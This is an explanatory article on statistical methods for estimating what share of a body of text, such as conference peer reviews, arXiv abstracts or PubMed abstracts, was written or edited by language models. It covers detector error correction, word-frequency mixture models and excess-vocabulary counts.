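# Estimating how much of a body of text involves AI, without judging any single text

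## Why a share can be estimated when single texts cannot be judged

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, now write or edit a good part of what people publish. Researchers, conference organisers and AI companies try to estimate how large that part is in particular collections, such as the peer reviews of one conference, a year of medical abstracts, or the posts on a platform. This share, usually written α (alpha), is the fraction of texts, or of sentences, in the collection that involve AI. An estimate of α describes only the collection, and it can be accurate to within a percentage point even when nobody can tell whether a particular text involved AI.

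Medical tests get some patients wrong, but epidemiologists can still use them to get a sound estimate of how common a condition is in a population if they know how often the test errs. Studies of AI text borrow this reasoning in two ways. Some run a detector over every text, count the texts it flags and correct the count for the detector's errors. Others don't classify individual texts and instead measure how often certain words appear. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applies this second method to peer reviews from AI conferences. Both methods use the same algebra and need numbers from outside the collection.

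### A detector and its two errors

A detector is a program that reads one text and labels it human, AI or, in some products, mixed. Most compute a score and flag the text when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the fraction of AI-assisted texts (texts that a language model wrote or edited at least in part) that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

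Suppose 10% of a conference's 10,000 reviews are AI-assisted. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 800 of the 1,000 AI-assisted reviews and 90 of the 9,000 human reviews, so about one flag in ten is wrong.

If the true share is instead 2%, the same detector flags 160 of the 200 AI-assisted reviews and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so 98 of its 258 flags, or 38%, are wrong. The detector's error rates have not changed, but human reviews now outnumber AI-assisted ones by more, so wrongly flagging even 1% of human reviews can lead to many wrongful accusations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that the fraction of positives that are right, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence of the disease as well as on the two error rates.

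### From the flagged fraction to the share

In the first example, the detector flags 890 reviews out of 10,000, or 8.9%, when the true share is 10%. In the second, it flags 2.6% when the true share is 2%. The flagged fraction can be too low or too high because missed AI texts lower it and false flags raise it. With these error rates, the two effects cancel only when the true share is about 4.8%.

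Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Flags come from two sources, AI-assisted texts and human ones:

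flagged fraction = detection rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Collecting the terms in α gives

share α = (flagged fraction − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the first example, this gives (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.079 / 0.79, or 10%. For the second, it gives 2%. The formula recovers the right share even though nobody knows which flags were wrong.

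The formula fails if the detector flags human and AI texts at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information. It can also give impossible answers, such as a share of minus 0.6% when a detector with an assumed false-positive rate of 1% flags only 0.5% of a collection. Unless such a result is due to chance, it means the assumed error rates do not fit the texts.

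Often nobody knows the detection rate. One option is to set it to 100%, as if the detector missed nothing. In the first example that gives 0.079 / 0.99, or 8.0%. This is a lower bound, so the true share is at least 8.0% if the false-positive rate is right. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, did this for papers on the preprint server arXiv, treating the miss rate of one of their methods as negligible.

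A fuller treatment estimates both rates and lets them vary. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online, to estimate how often their detectors flag human writing, and benchmark texts of known origin to estimate how often the detectors catch AI writing. They let the false-positive rate differ by language, length and type of site. Detection rates can also vary severely. One detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only on English pages. After correction, they estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the uncorrected count of flags is well above the corrected estimate, which is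 close to zero.

### The same algebra without a detector

Nothing in the derivation requires that the thing being counted is a flag. It can be any feature that turns up at different rates in human and AI writing, for instance a marker word, meaning a word such as "delve" or "underscore" that language models use much more often than people did before 2023. The general form is a mixture identity:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

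and, solved for the share,

α = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (AI frequency − human frequency)

If a marker word occurs in 0.5% of human sentences, 6.5% of AI sentences and 1.1% of the sentences in a collection, the AI share of that collection is (1.1 − 0.5) / (6.5 − 0.5), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen's correction is the special case in which the feature is a detector's flag, so the human frequency is the false-positive rate and the AI frequency is the detection rate. Liang and colleagues write the mixture as (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the AI share and P and Q are the whole distributions of word use in human and AI text, rather than the frequencies of a single word.

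Only the left-hand side comes from the collection, so researchers have to get both frequencies on the right from other sources. The human frequency, or baseline, is how often the word would appear today if nobody used a language model. Researchers usually take it from texts written before ChatGPT, and so assume either that human habits have not changed since then or that they can forecast the change. The AI frequency comes from reference AI text, which researchers typically produce by prompting a model themselves. Its accuracy depends on how closely their prompts and models match the ones that real authors used, which nobody observes.

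### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Two kinds of error affect any such estimate, and they behave quite differently. Sampling error arises because a finite collection contains, by luck, a few more or fewer flags than the rates would predict. If the error rates are known, Edwards and colleagues give its size (the standard error) as

√[flagged fraction × (1 − flagged fraction) / number of texts] / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

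For the 10,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 9.3% to 10.7%. With a million reviews, the interval would be a tenth as wide.

Systematic error comes from a wrong assumption. Suppose the share is still 10% and the detection rate 80%, but the true false-positive rate is 3%, not the 1% the analyst assumes. The detector now flags 800 AI-assisted reviews and 270 human ones, or 10.7% of the total, and the formula gives (0.107 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 12.3%. A million reviews would also give 12.3%, with an interval from about 12.2% to 12.4%, because more data narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error.

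Understating the false-positive rate inflates the estimate even when there is no AI text, so with a true share of zero, the same mistake would give an estimate of 2.5%. An error in the detection rate scales the estimate. If the detector catches 40% of AI-assisted reviews rather than the assumed 80%, a true share of 10% comes out as 4.9%, and a true share of zero still comes out as zero. Word-count estimates have the same weakness. If people have started using the marker word from the earlier example in 0.8% of their own sentences instead of 0.5%, an analyst who keeps the old baseline will estimate 14.5% instead of 10%.

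The error rates also have sampling error, because they are measured on a limited number of cases. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa. The raw positive rate was 5.3%. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. Around four fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was measured on only 32 people without HIV, so testing more pregnant women would hardly have narrowed the interval.

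A null test, which runs the method on texts where the right answer is zero, can expose part of the systematic error. Elazar and Antoniak did this with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, a period in which ChatGPT could have affected only the last few weeks. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of them. The word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues, applied to the same period, reported that 13.1% of review papers (surveys and position papers) and 1.9% of other papers were AI-generated. Elazar and Antoniak subtracted these false signals with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which assumes that they have stayed the same size since. Even after the correction, the estimates for review papers in 2025 differ, at 28.2% by word frequency and 43.3% by Pangram. The Pangram figure is based on roughly a hundred review papers, so chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of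 it. A null test also cannot measure the detection rate, because it contains no AI text.

### Whether a single text can be judged

In 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland reached what looked like opposite conclusions about detection. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on the performance of any detector whatever. They measure performance by the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ceiling depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing (TV), a number that runs from 0, when both produce every text with the same probability, to 1, when they have no texts in common:

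AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.1 the best possible detector reaches about 0.6, and at 0.2 it reaches 0.68. Detecting more than 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate below 1%, roughly the minimum one would want before accusing anyone of plagiarism, requires a distance of at least 0.89. The theorem is not in doubt, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models write more like people and so shrink the distance. The evidence offered for that assumption was thin, consisting of a toy language and a coarse measurement on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

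Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the ceiling but pointed out that it applies to one text at a time, and often many are available, such as all the posts from one Twitter account. If the same source wrote all of them, the distance between a bundle of n human texts and a bundle of n AI texts grows towards 1 exponentially fast in n, as long as single human and AI texts differ at all in distribution. By their bound, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε is on the order of (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)), where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. In a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*,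 Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found no contradiction between the two results, since they concern different amounts of text.

A collection of reviews differs somewhat from the case Chakraborty and colleagues considered, because many people wrote it, some with AI and some without. Averaging over many texts still makes it possible to estimate the share, in much the same way. At a distance of 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of AI texts, so it is nearly useless for judging single texts. But if it catches that 11% in a collection of a million texts with a true share of 10%, it flags 2% of the collection, and from that the formula recovers the true share to within about 0.3 percentage points.

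The estimate is extremely sensitive to its assumptions. If the true false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same calculation would give 10.9%. Averaging over a large collection can reveal a weak signal, but only if the human baseline is known very precisely.

### What detectors achieve in 2025 and 2026

Since that dispute, the pessimists have so far been wrong about text written entirely by a model. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. Open-source detectors did far worse, wrongly flagging up to 78% of human texts, according to BFI's research brief on the study (2025). By November 2026, general-purpose models had caught up with specialized detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one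 text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a plain prompt, with Pangram 4.1. Each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

A small test can make a detector look more accurate than the evidence shows. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and its rival GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, and describes this as a zero false-positive rate. But with no errors in 200 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would matter a lot in a collection where only 2% of texts involve AI. With no errors in 9,687 trials, that limit falls to about 0.03%, at least for texts like those tested.

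The detection rate is much less settled. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught almost everything that models wrote from a basic prompt. When a model imitated an author's style after seeing five of their passages, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its texts, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. According to Chicago Booth's account of the Jabarian and Imas study, the commercial tools also lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words.

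Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and ran the results through the detector Pangram 3.3.2. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, though the miss rate did not rise steadily with newer models. It also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. In a set where exactly 10% of the abstracts are rewrites, Pangram would flag about 9.4% of the set if every rewrite came from GPT-5, but about 2% if every rewrite came from Muse-Glimmer. With false positives this rare, the Rogan-Gladen correction has almost nothing to subtract. It mainly divides by roughly the share of rewrites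 the detector catches, which depends on a mix of models that nobody observes. A flag from a good detector can now be strong evidence about a single text, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence, so the count of flags still needs correcting to give a share.

### What the percentage counts

Even a perfect method needs a definition of what it counts. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews of 20 sentences each. A model wrote 100 of them from start to finish. In each of another 300, the reviewer had a model rewrite five sentences, and the remaining 600 contain no AI text. Then 10% of the reviews are fully AI-generated, 40% contain some AI text, and 17.5% of all sentences come from a model. A headline could report any of these figures as the share that "is AI".

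Published estimates differ in what they count. Liang and colleagues count sentences that a model wrote or substantially modified, Visokay and colleagues count pages with any fully AI-generated or AI-edited text, and Elazar and Antoniak mostly count abstracts. Counting abstracts rather than full papers makes a large difference. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose title and abstract it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them again. Many authors apparently use a model for the abstract and write more of the rest themselves.

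There is no natural cutoff for how much AI editing makes a text count as AI prose. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues use count any text that has passed through a model, including a set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. The two definitions give different labels so often that Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts. The definition also affects error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose by an order of magnitude when the count included "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts. An analyst who widens the definition of AI use therefore needs a new false-positive rate.

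Headlines usually omit two further distinctions. The first is whether a share covers everything that exists at some date or only what is new. The 24% reported by Visokay and colleagues covers all the pages in a crawl, including old ones, so it is not the share of newly published pages. The second, drawn by Desai and colleagues, is between a text's prose and its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. Either can come from a person or a model, but nearly all of these methods measure wording. A reviewer who asks a model for objections to a paper and writes them up in her own words adds nothing to a count of AI prose, while one who has a model polish the English of her own objections may well be counted.

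## Peer reviews at AI conferences, 2023-2024: fitting a mixture of human and AI word use

Before an AI conference accepts a paper, several researchers in the field review it, each writing an assessment and giving a score. Some of the largest conferences publish these reviews on the website OpenReview, and the reviews go back to well before ChatGPT. This gives researchers tens of thousands of reviews that people certainly wrote, along with the papers and instructions those reviewers worked from, which is nearly everything the mixture method needs.

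Liang and colleagues used this record to estimate the AI share of the reviews that four conferences collected in 2023. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) cover machine learning in general, CoRL covers robot learning, and EMNLP covers language processing. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable". The method combines many such shifts into one estimate of α.

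### Two sets of word frequencies

Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022 as the human text. To produce the reference AI text, they gave GPT-4 the text of papers and told it to review each one under the usual headings, such as summary, strengths and weaknesses. Liang (2026) explains in the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that they used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because ChatGPT offered it while the reviewers were at work.

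They then split all the reviews into sentences and kept only the adjectives, leaving out technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. For each adjective t, they computed p(t), the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the fraction of AI sentences that contain it.

These numbers give the probability of any sentence's pattern of adjectives. For a human author it is

P(sentence) = product of p(t) over the adjectives in the sentence × product of (1 − p(t)) over all the other adjectives in the vocabulary

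and Q(sentence), the probability for an AI author, is the same product with q(t) in place of p(t). Absent adjectives count too, though each one usually tells little. The formula treats adjectives as independent of one another, which they are not: an author who calls a paper "commendable" is probably more inclined to call it "meticulous" as well. Liang and colleagues accept this error to keep the calculation manageable, and check afterwards how much harm it does.

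### Finding the share that fits best

If a fraction α of the sentences come from a model, the probability of a given sentence is (1 − α)P + αQ. Multiplying this over all the sentences gives the probability of the whole collection, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L(α) = sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α)P(sentence) + αQ(sentence)]

The estimate is the α that maximizes L(α), which is the share that makes the observed text most probable. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

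With a single marker word, the procedure reduces to the mixture identity. Suppose the word occurs in 0.001 of human sentences, 0.03 of AI sentences and 0.004 of the sentences in the collection. The likelihood is highest where the mixture predicts exactly the observed frequency:

0.001 × (1 − α) + 0.03 × α = 0.004, so α = 0.003 / 0.029, or about 10%

At that share, a sentence containing the word has a 78% chance of coming from a model, and a sentence without it has a 10% chance. The word is absent from 97% of AI sentences, so for nearly every sentence the calculation gives a result close to the average. The estimate for the collection is still sound if the two frequencies are right.

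Using many adjectives gives more evidence per sentence. If one word is 30 times as common in AI sentences as in human ones, and a second is 10 times as common, a sentence with both words is 30 × 10 = 300 times as likely under Q as under P. That number probably overstates the evidence, because it assumes the words occur independently. The procedure only counts words, so it takes about 70 arithmetic operations per sentence, compared with 2.7 billion for the least computationally demanding detector that Liang and colleagues compared it with.

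Liang also proves that the estimate approaches the true share as the number of texts grows. The proof assumes that P and Q are known exactly, so it covers only sampling error.

### Testing the method on known mixtures

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews written just before ChatGPT's release with new GPT-4 reviews, which made up a known share of each mixture, from 0% to 25%. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points on ICLR 2023 reviews and was at most 2.4 points on CoRL 2022 reviews, even though the word frequencies came only from ICLR. The method overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones. On ICLR 2023, it estimated 1.6% when the true share was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%.

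The detectors did much worse. One of them, RADAR, flagged 99% of sentences whatever the true share of AI text, and another flagged almost none. The best detector, a classifier that Liang and colleagues trained on the same reviews, was off by as much as 6.2 points on ICLR 2023 and 11.2 on NeurIPS 2022.

This comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because Liang and colleagues used its raw count of flags as the estimate. On ICLR 2023 it flagged 1.1% of sentences when no AI text was present and 18.8% when the share was 25%, which implies a detection rate of about 72%. With those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have raised its estimate from 8.0% to 9.7% when the true share was 10%. But the correction would not have carried over to NeurIPS 2022, where the same rates give a corrected estimate of about 18% for a true share of 25%, compared with 24.1% from the mixture method. So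 the advantage of counting adjectives was that their frequencies changed little from one conference to the next.

Adjective use also changed little from year to year, at least before ChatGPT. For NeurIPS reviews from 2019 to 2022, when the correct estimate was zero, the estimate based on adjectives stayed between 1.4% and 1.9%. The estimate based on nouns was 2.1% in 2019 and 3.8% in 2022, probably because nouns depend on the papers' topics, which change over time.

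### What the reviews of 2023 showed

The table gives the estimated share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially modified. The first two columns of figures contain the main results. The others give estimates made with different kinds of words, or with GPT-3.5 as the source of the reference text.

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | Reviews from 2023 | With adverbs | With verbs | With nouns | With GPT-3.5 as reference |
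|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 24.0% |

The 95% intervals for the main results are narrow, at most 0.7 points either way, but they cover only sampling error. The spread across each row is a better guide to the real uncertainty. Every version of the calculation shows a sharp rise after ChatGPT, so the rise is hardly in doubt. The level is less certain, and for EMNLP the estimate ranges from 11.7% to 25.5% depending on which words one counts. Liang and colleagues prefer adjectives because counting them gave the best results on the known mixtures. That is a good reason, but the AI text in those mixtures consisted only of reviews that GPT-4 wrote itself.

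Readers can also use the validation to correct the main results for the method's known bias. The correction lowers the estimate from 10.6% to about 10% for ICLR reviews, from 9.1% to about 8% for NeurIPS, and from 6.5% to a little under 5% for CoRL.

Liang and colleagues fitted a separate model for reviews at 15 Nature group journals and found no significant rise. The estimate went from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, an increase smaller than the method's error when the true share is zero. Timing may explain part of the contrast with the conferences. The journal data use acceptance dates, and journals often take many months to accept a paper, so some reviews of papers accepted in 2023 probably predate ChatGPT.

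All these figures describe the first year in which reviewers could use ChatGPT, when the available models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their early competitors. They do not show how much AI text reviews contain today.

### Proofreading and outlines

A reviewer might use a model only to fix grammar, and counting that as AI writing would be misleading. To see how much proofreading alone raises the estimates, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread reviews written before its release, changing as little as possible. The estimates rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, for instance from 1.5% to 2.2% on ICLR 2023. Even if every reviewer had proofread this way, it would explain less than a tenth of the rise at ICLR.

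A reviewer might read the paper, jot down a few points and ask a model to turn them into a full review. To simulate this, Liang and colleagues had a model reduce real reviews to outlines and then expand the outlines into reviews. The method counted these expanded reviews almost as fully as reviews that GPT-4 had written from the paper alone. When the true share was 10%, it estimated 10.6% on ICLR 2023 and 9.8% on NeurIPS 2022. At 25%, its estimates were too low, at 22.7% and 20.6%.

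The 10.6% at ICLR could therefore consist entirely of reviews whose judgments came from people. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews. Their data neither support nor contradict this, because the adjectives in a review show almost nothing about who found the flaw in a proof. Many people also ask a model to make a draft clearer or more polished, which changes the text more than proofreading does but less than expanding an outline does. Neither of the two tests shows how much of this editing the method would count.

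### Which reviews contained more AI text

The method works on any large enough group of sentences, so Liang and colleagues could split the reviews into groups and estimate how much of the text in each involved AI.

| Reviews compared | ICLR 2024 | NeurIPS 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted earlier / in the last three days before the deadline | 8.8% / 11.3% | 7.7% / 9.5% |
| Reviewer's stated confidence 3 or more / 2 or less, out of 5 | 10.7% / 13.2% | 8.9% / 10.3% |
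| Reviewer replied in the discussion four or more times / never | 3.6% / 13.3% | 1.9% / 12.8% |
| Contains "et al." (a sign of citations) / does not | 6.5% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 10.2% |
| Least / most similar to the other reviews of the same paper | 7.2% / 13.1% | 6.1% / 11.6% |

The differences by number of replies are large and steady. At both conferences, the estimate is more than two thirds lower for reviewers who replied most than for those who never replied. The differences by confidence are small, and at CoRL and EMNLP they are within sampling error.

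The table shows correlations, which are not enough to tell whether AI use caused these differences or lazy reviewers were more likely to use AI. Liang and colleagues suggest that taking on too many papers may lead reviewers both to rely on a model and to skip the discussion. People who used ChatGPT may have been less likely to cite sources anyway. Low confidence could lead a reviewer to ask a model for help, or using the model could leave the reviewer less sure of the result. For similarity, Liang and colleagues compared numerical representations of the reviews' content and found more AI text in the reviews closest to the average for the paper under review. Models may keep making the same comments, or reviewers with only obvious things to say may be more likely to use models. Choosing between these explanations would take an experiment, or at least data on how the same reviewers wrote before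 they had ChatGPT.

Differences in how people write could also explain these gaps. The method uses one set of human word frequencies for all the groups, but people who write hasty, general reviews may always have used words like "valuable" and "comprehensive" more than people who write detailed ones. The estimated AI share would then be higher for hasty reviews even if nobody had used a model. The same bias could affect the estimates by research area, which range from 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning to 20.9% for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Running the same splits on reviews from before ChatGPT, where every share should be zero, would show how much of each gap is false, but the published comparisons cover only later reviews. The bias would have to be very large to produce the gap in replies, but it could easily account for the gap in confidence.

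### How the answer depends on the reference text

The main objection to the method is that the estimate depends on Q, and so on the analyst's guess about which models and prompts the reviewers used.

In the one-word example, the word's frequency in the collection has risen from 0.001 to 0.004. If the analyst creates the reference text by asking a model for whole new reviews, and the word appears in 0.03 of its sentences, the estimated AI share is 0.003 / 0.029, or about 10%. If the analyst instead asks the model to lightly revise human text, and the word appears in only 0.016 of the sentences, the estimate for the same collection is 0.003 / 0.015, or 20%. A small amount of heavily rewritten text and a larger amount of lightly revised text can produce the same word frequency, and the analyst's prompt determines which of the two the estimate describes.

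Two estimates of the AI share in computer-science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, both for early 2024, differ by a factor of two. A second study by Liang's team put the share at up to 17.5%, as Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) note in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) put it at about 35%, a figure that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*. Geng and Trotta used a different reference text, which GPT-3.5 produced when told simply to revise the sentences. The gap is about what one would expect from that difference, but the studies also differ in other ways, including the words they count, so the reference text may not explain all of it. Liang's team later extended its estimates to September 2024 and got 22.5%, still well below Geng and Trotta's figure for early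 that year.

For the reviews, changing only the prompt increased the error less. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 reviews from a longer and quite different prompt, the largest error grew from 2.4 to 3.9 points. But that prompt still asked for a complete review, so the test didn't cover reviews that GPT-4 had only revised.

Using GPT-3.5 as the reference model mattered more, raising the ICLR 2024 estimate from 10.6% to 16.3%. Liang and colleagues describe their findings as robust to this change, which is fair for the trend but overstates the stability of the level. Their validation shows that an estimator built on GPT-3.5 overestimates the share of text written with GPT-4. If the reviewers used GPT-4, 16.3% therefore corresponds to a true share of about 12%. If they used GPT-3.5, it corresponds to about 15%. Many reviewers may well have used GPT-3.5, since ChatGPT's free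 version ran on it at the time.

In the dissertation, Liang also tests the method with two other models, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The estimates were again within about four points of the truth, but in each test the same model had written both the reference text and the AI text being measured. These results show that the method can work for other models when the analyst picks the right one, but not how well it works when reviewers use several models and the analyst knows only one.

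### When the reference model is out of date

Choosing a model becomes harder as models change. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The models were released between late 2022 and December 2025. The newer ones have dropped "delve" and "intricate", which were once signs of ChatGPT use. Most of the models use "furthermore" heavily, but OpenAI's GPT-5 nano does not. In real arXiv abstracts, "furthermore" became much more common and then fell back close to its old trend, while "together" became rarer and then more common.

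If the reference text comes from an older model, a method that counts such words will miss much of the newer AI text. The marker word that GPT-4 puts in 0.03 of its sentences might appear in only 0.005 of a newer model's. If that newer model writes 40% of a collection, the word will appear in 0.0026 of all the sentences, and an analyst who still uses GPT-4 text as the reference will estimate an AI share of 5.5%. The estimate could fall from one year to the next while the true share rises.

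Geng and colleagues try to avoid this by fitting all the models at once. They extend each word's trend from 2015 to 2021 in a straight line to predict how often people would use it now. Then they look for the mix of human text and text from each model that best explains the departures from those predictions across 2,741 common words. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5 rises after 2022 and then declines as the shares of other models grow. Someone tracking only GPT-3.5's vocabulary might have mistaken that decline for a decline in AI use.

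This approach cannot reliably divide the total among different models because they write too similarly. Its estimates also fluctuate much more when it uses only very common words, such as "the" and "of". The study covers abstracts, so it doesn't directly show how far estimates for peer reviews have drifted. But reviewers have access to the same new models as authors, so the adjectives they use have probably changed since 2023.

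### From whole conferences to single reviews

Liang's team later applied the estimator to scientific papers, consumer complaints and press releases. At least two studies from 2026 apply it to newer conference reviews, but they use it to label individual reviews, which Liang's team did not design it to do.

Sharma and colleagues fit a separate α to each review and count the review as AI-assisted if α exceeds 15%. By this rule, 15.5% of the reviews in their ICLR 2024 data and 26.65% of those at ICLR 2025 are AI-assisted. These are shares of reviews, so they can't be compared with the 10.6% above, which is a share of sentences.

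A typical review has only about 26 sentences, which is few for a method that relies on averaging. With nearly 28,000 reviews, the interval for ICLR 2024 was about 0.2 percentage points either way. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews, so the interval for one review would be roughly 30 points either way. A threshold of 15% is well within that range, so many of the labels must be wrong. The validation on large mixtures doesn't measure how many human reviews the rule flags.

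The reference word frequencies are also a problem, because Sharma and colleagues took them ready-made from abstracts of computer-science papers and AI paraphrases of those abstracts, while reviews contain far more praise and criticism. Such a mismatch can produce a large false signal of AI use, like the one Elazar and Antoniak found in survey and position papers with their null test. Sharma and colleagues point to an error in the opposite direction, since their reference covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and may miss text from Claude or Gemini. The estimated rise between the two years is more credible than the estimate for either year, because the false signal from human reviews was probably similar in both.

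Noisy labels can still be useful for comparing groups. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of 10,945 papers that had each received at least one review labeled AI-assisted and one that was not, which rules out differences between papers as an explanation. For papers without signs of AI writing, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.24 points higher on a ten-point scale. Random mistakes in the labels would tend to shrink this gap, so the true gap may be larger. It could still reflect differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't, more than any effect of the AI.

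Before running the estimator, Wu and colleagues count a review as unassisted if it contains none of the words on a list of AI favourites. They label 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 as AI-assisted, about 15% of the reviews in their data. The rule of Sharma and colleagues gives about 22% for the same two conferences, which is about half again as high, even though both groups use versions of the same estimator on largely the same reviews. The word list also reflects the vocabulary of 2023, so the filter counts a review as unassisted if it comes from a model that has stopped using those words.

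Wu and colleagues then compare the flagged reviews with reviews from before ChatGPT, and find that at ICLR the flagged ones comment less on originality and clarity. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from any other changes in reviewing between those years. An estimate for a whole conference reveals nothing about any particular reviewer, which Liang's dissertation describes as one of the method's main strengths. Labelling reviews one by one removes this protection, because people may ask who wrote the flagged reviews.

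## Biomedical papers: counting excess words against a forecast of human writing

During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists estimated the death toll without establishing what each person had died of. They forecast the number of deaths expected in a normal year and subtracted it from the number that occurred. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to word frequencies in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Their method requires a forecast of human writing but no reference AI text, so it avoids the guess about models and prompts that the mixture method requires. However, its basic version gives only a lower bound on the share of texts involving AI.

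### Excess words in PubMed abstracts

Kobak and colleagues took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each word and year, they computed the fraction of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then forecast its frequency in 2024 from the change between 2021 and 2022:

expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

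If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, the researchers used its 2022 frequency as the forecast instead of projecting the decline forward, which makes the excess smaller. They left 2023 data out of the forecast because authors could already use ChatGPT that year.

In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as forecast, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many, though both words are still fairly rare. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio is modest, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than forecast.

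Vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its forecast by more than one percentage point. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words met their criteria for an excess word, and in 2024, 454 did. They sorted the excess words into content words and style words without looking at which year each came from. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as "remdesivir", whose jump is explained by the new disease. Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words, mostly verbs, and it is hard to think of a research topic that would explain a jump in a word like "underscores".

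### Why the excess is a lower bound

The mixture identity, rearranged, shows what the excess measures:

observed frequency − human frequency = α × (AI frequency − human frequency)

No frequency can be higher than 1, so the bracket on the right is at most 1 and the excess is at most the share α. If the forecast for "potential" is right, at least 5.2% of 2024 abstracts involved AI.

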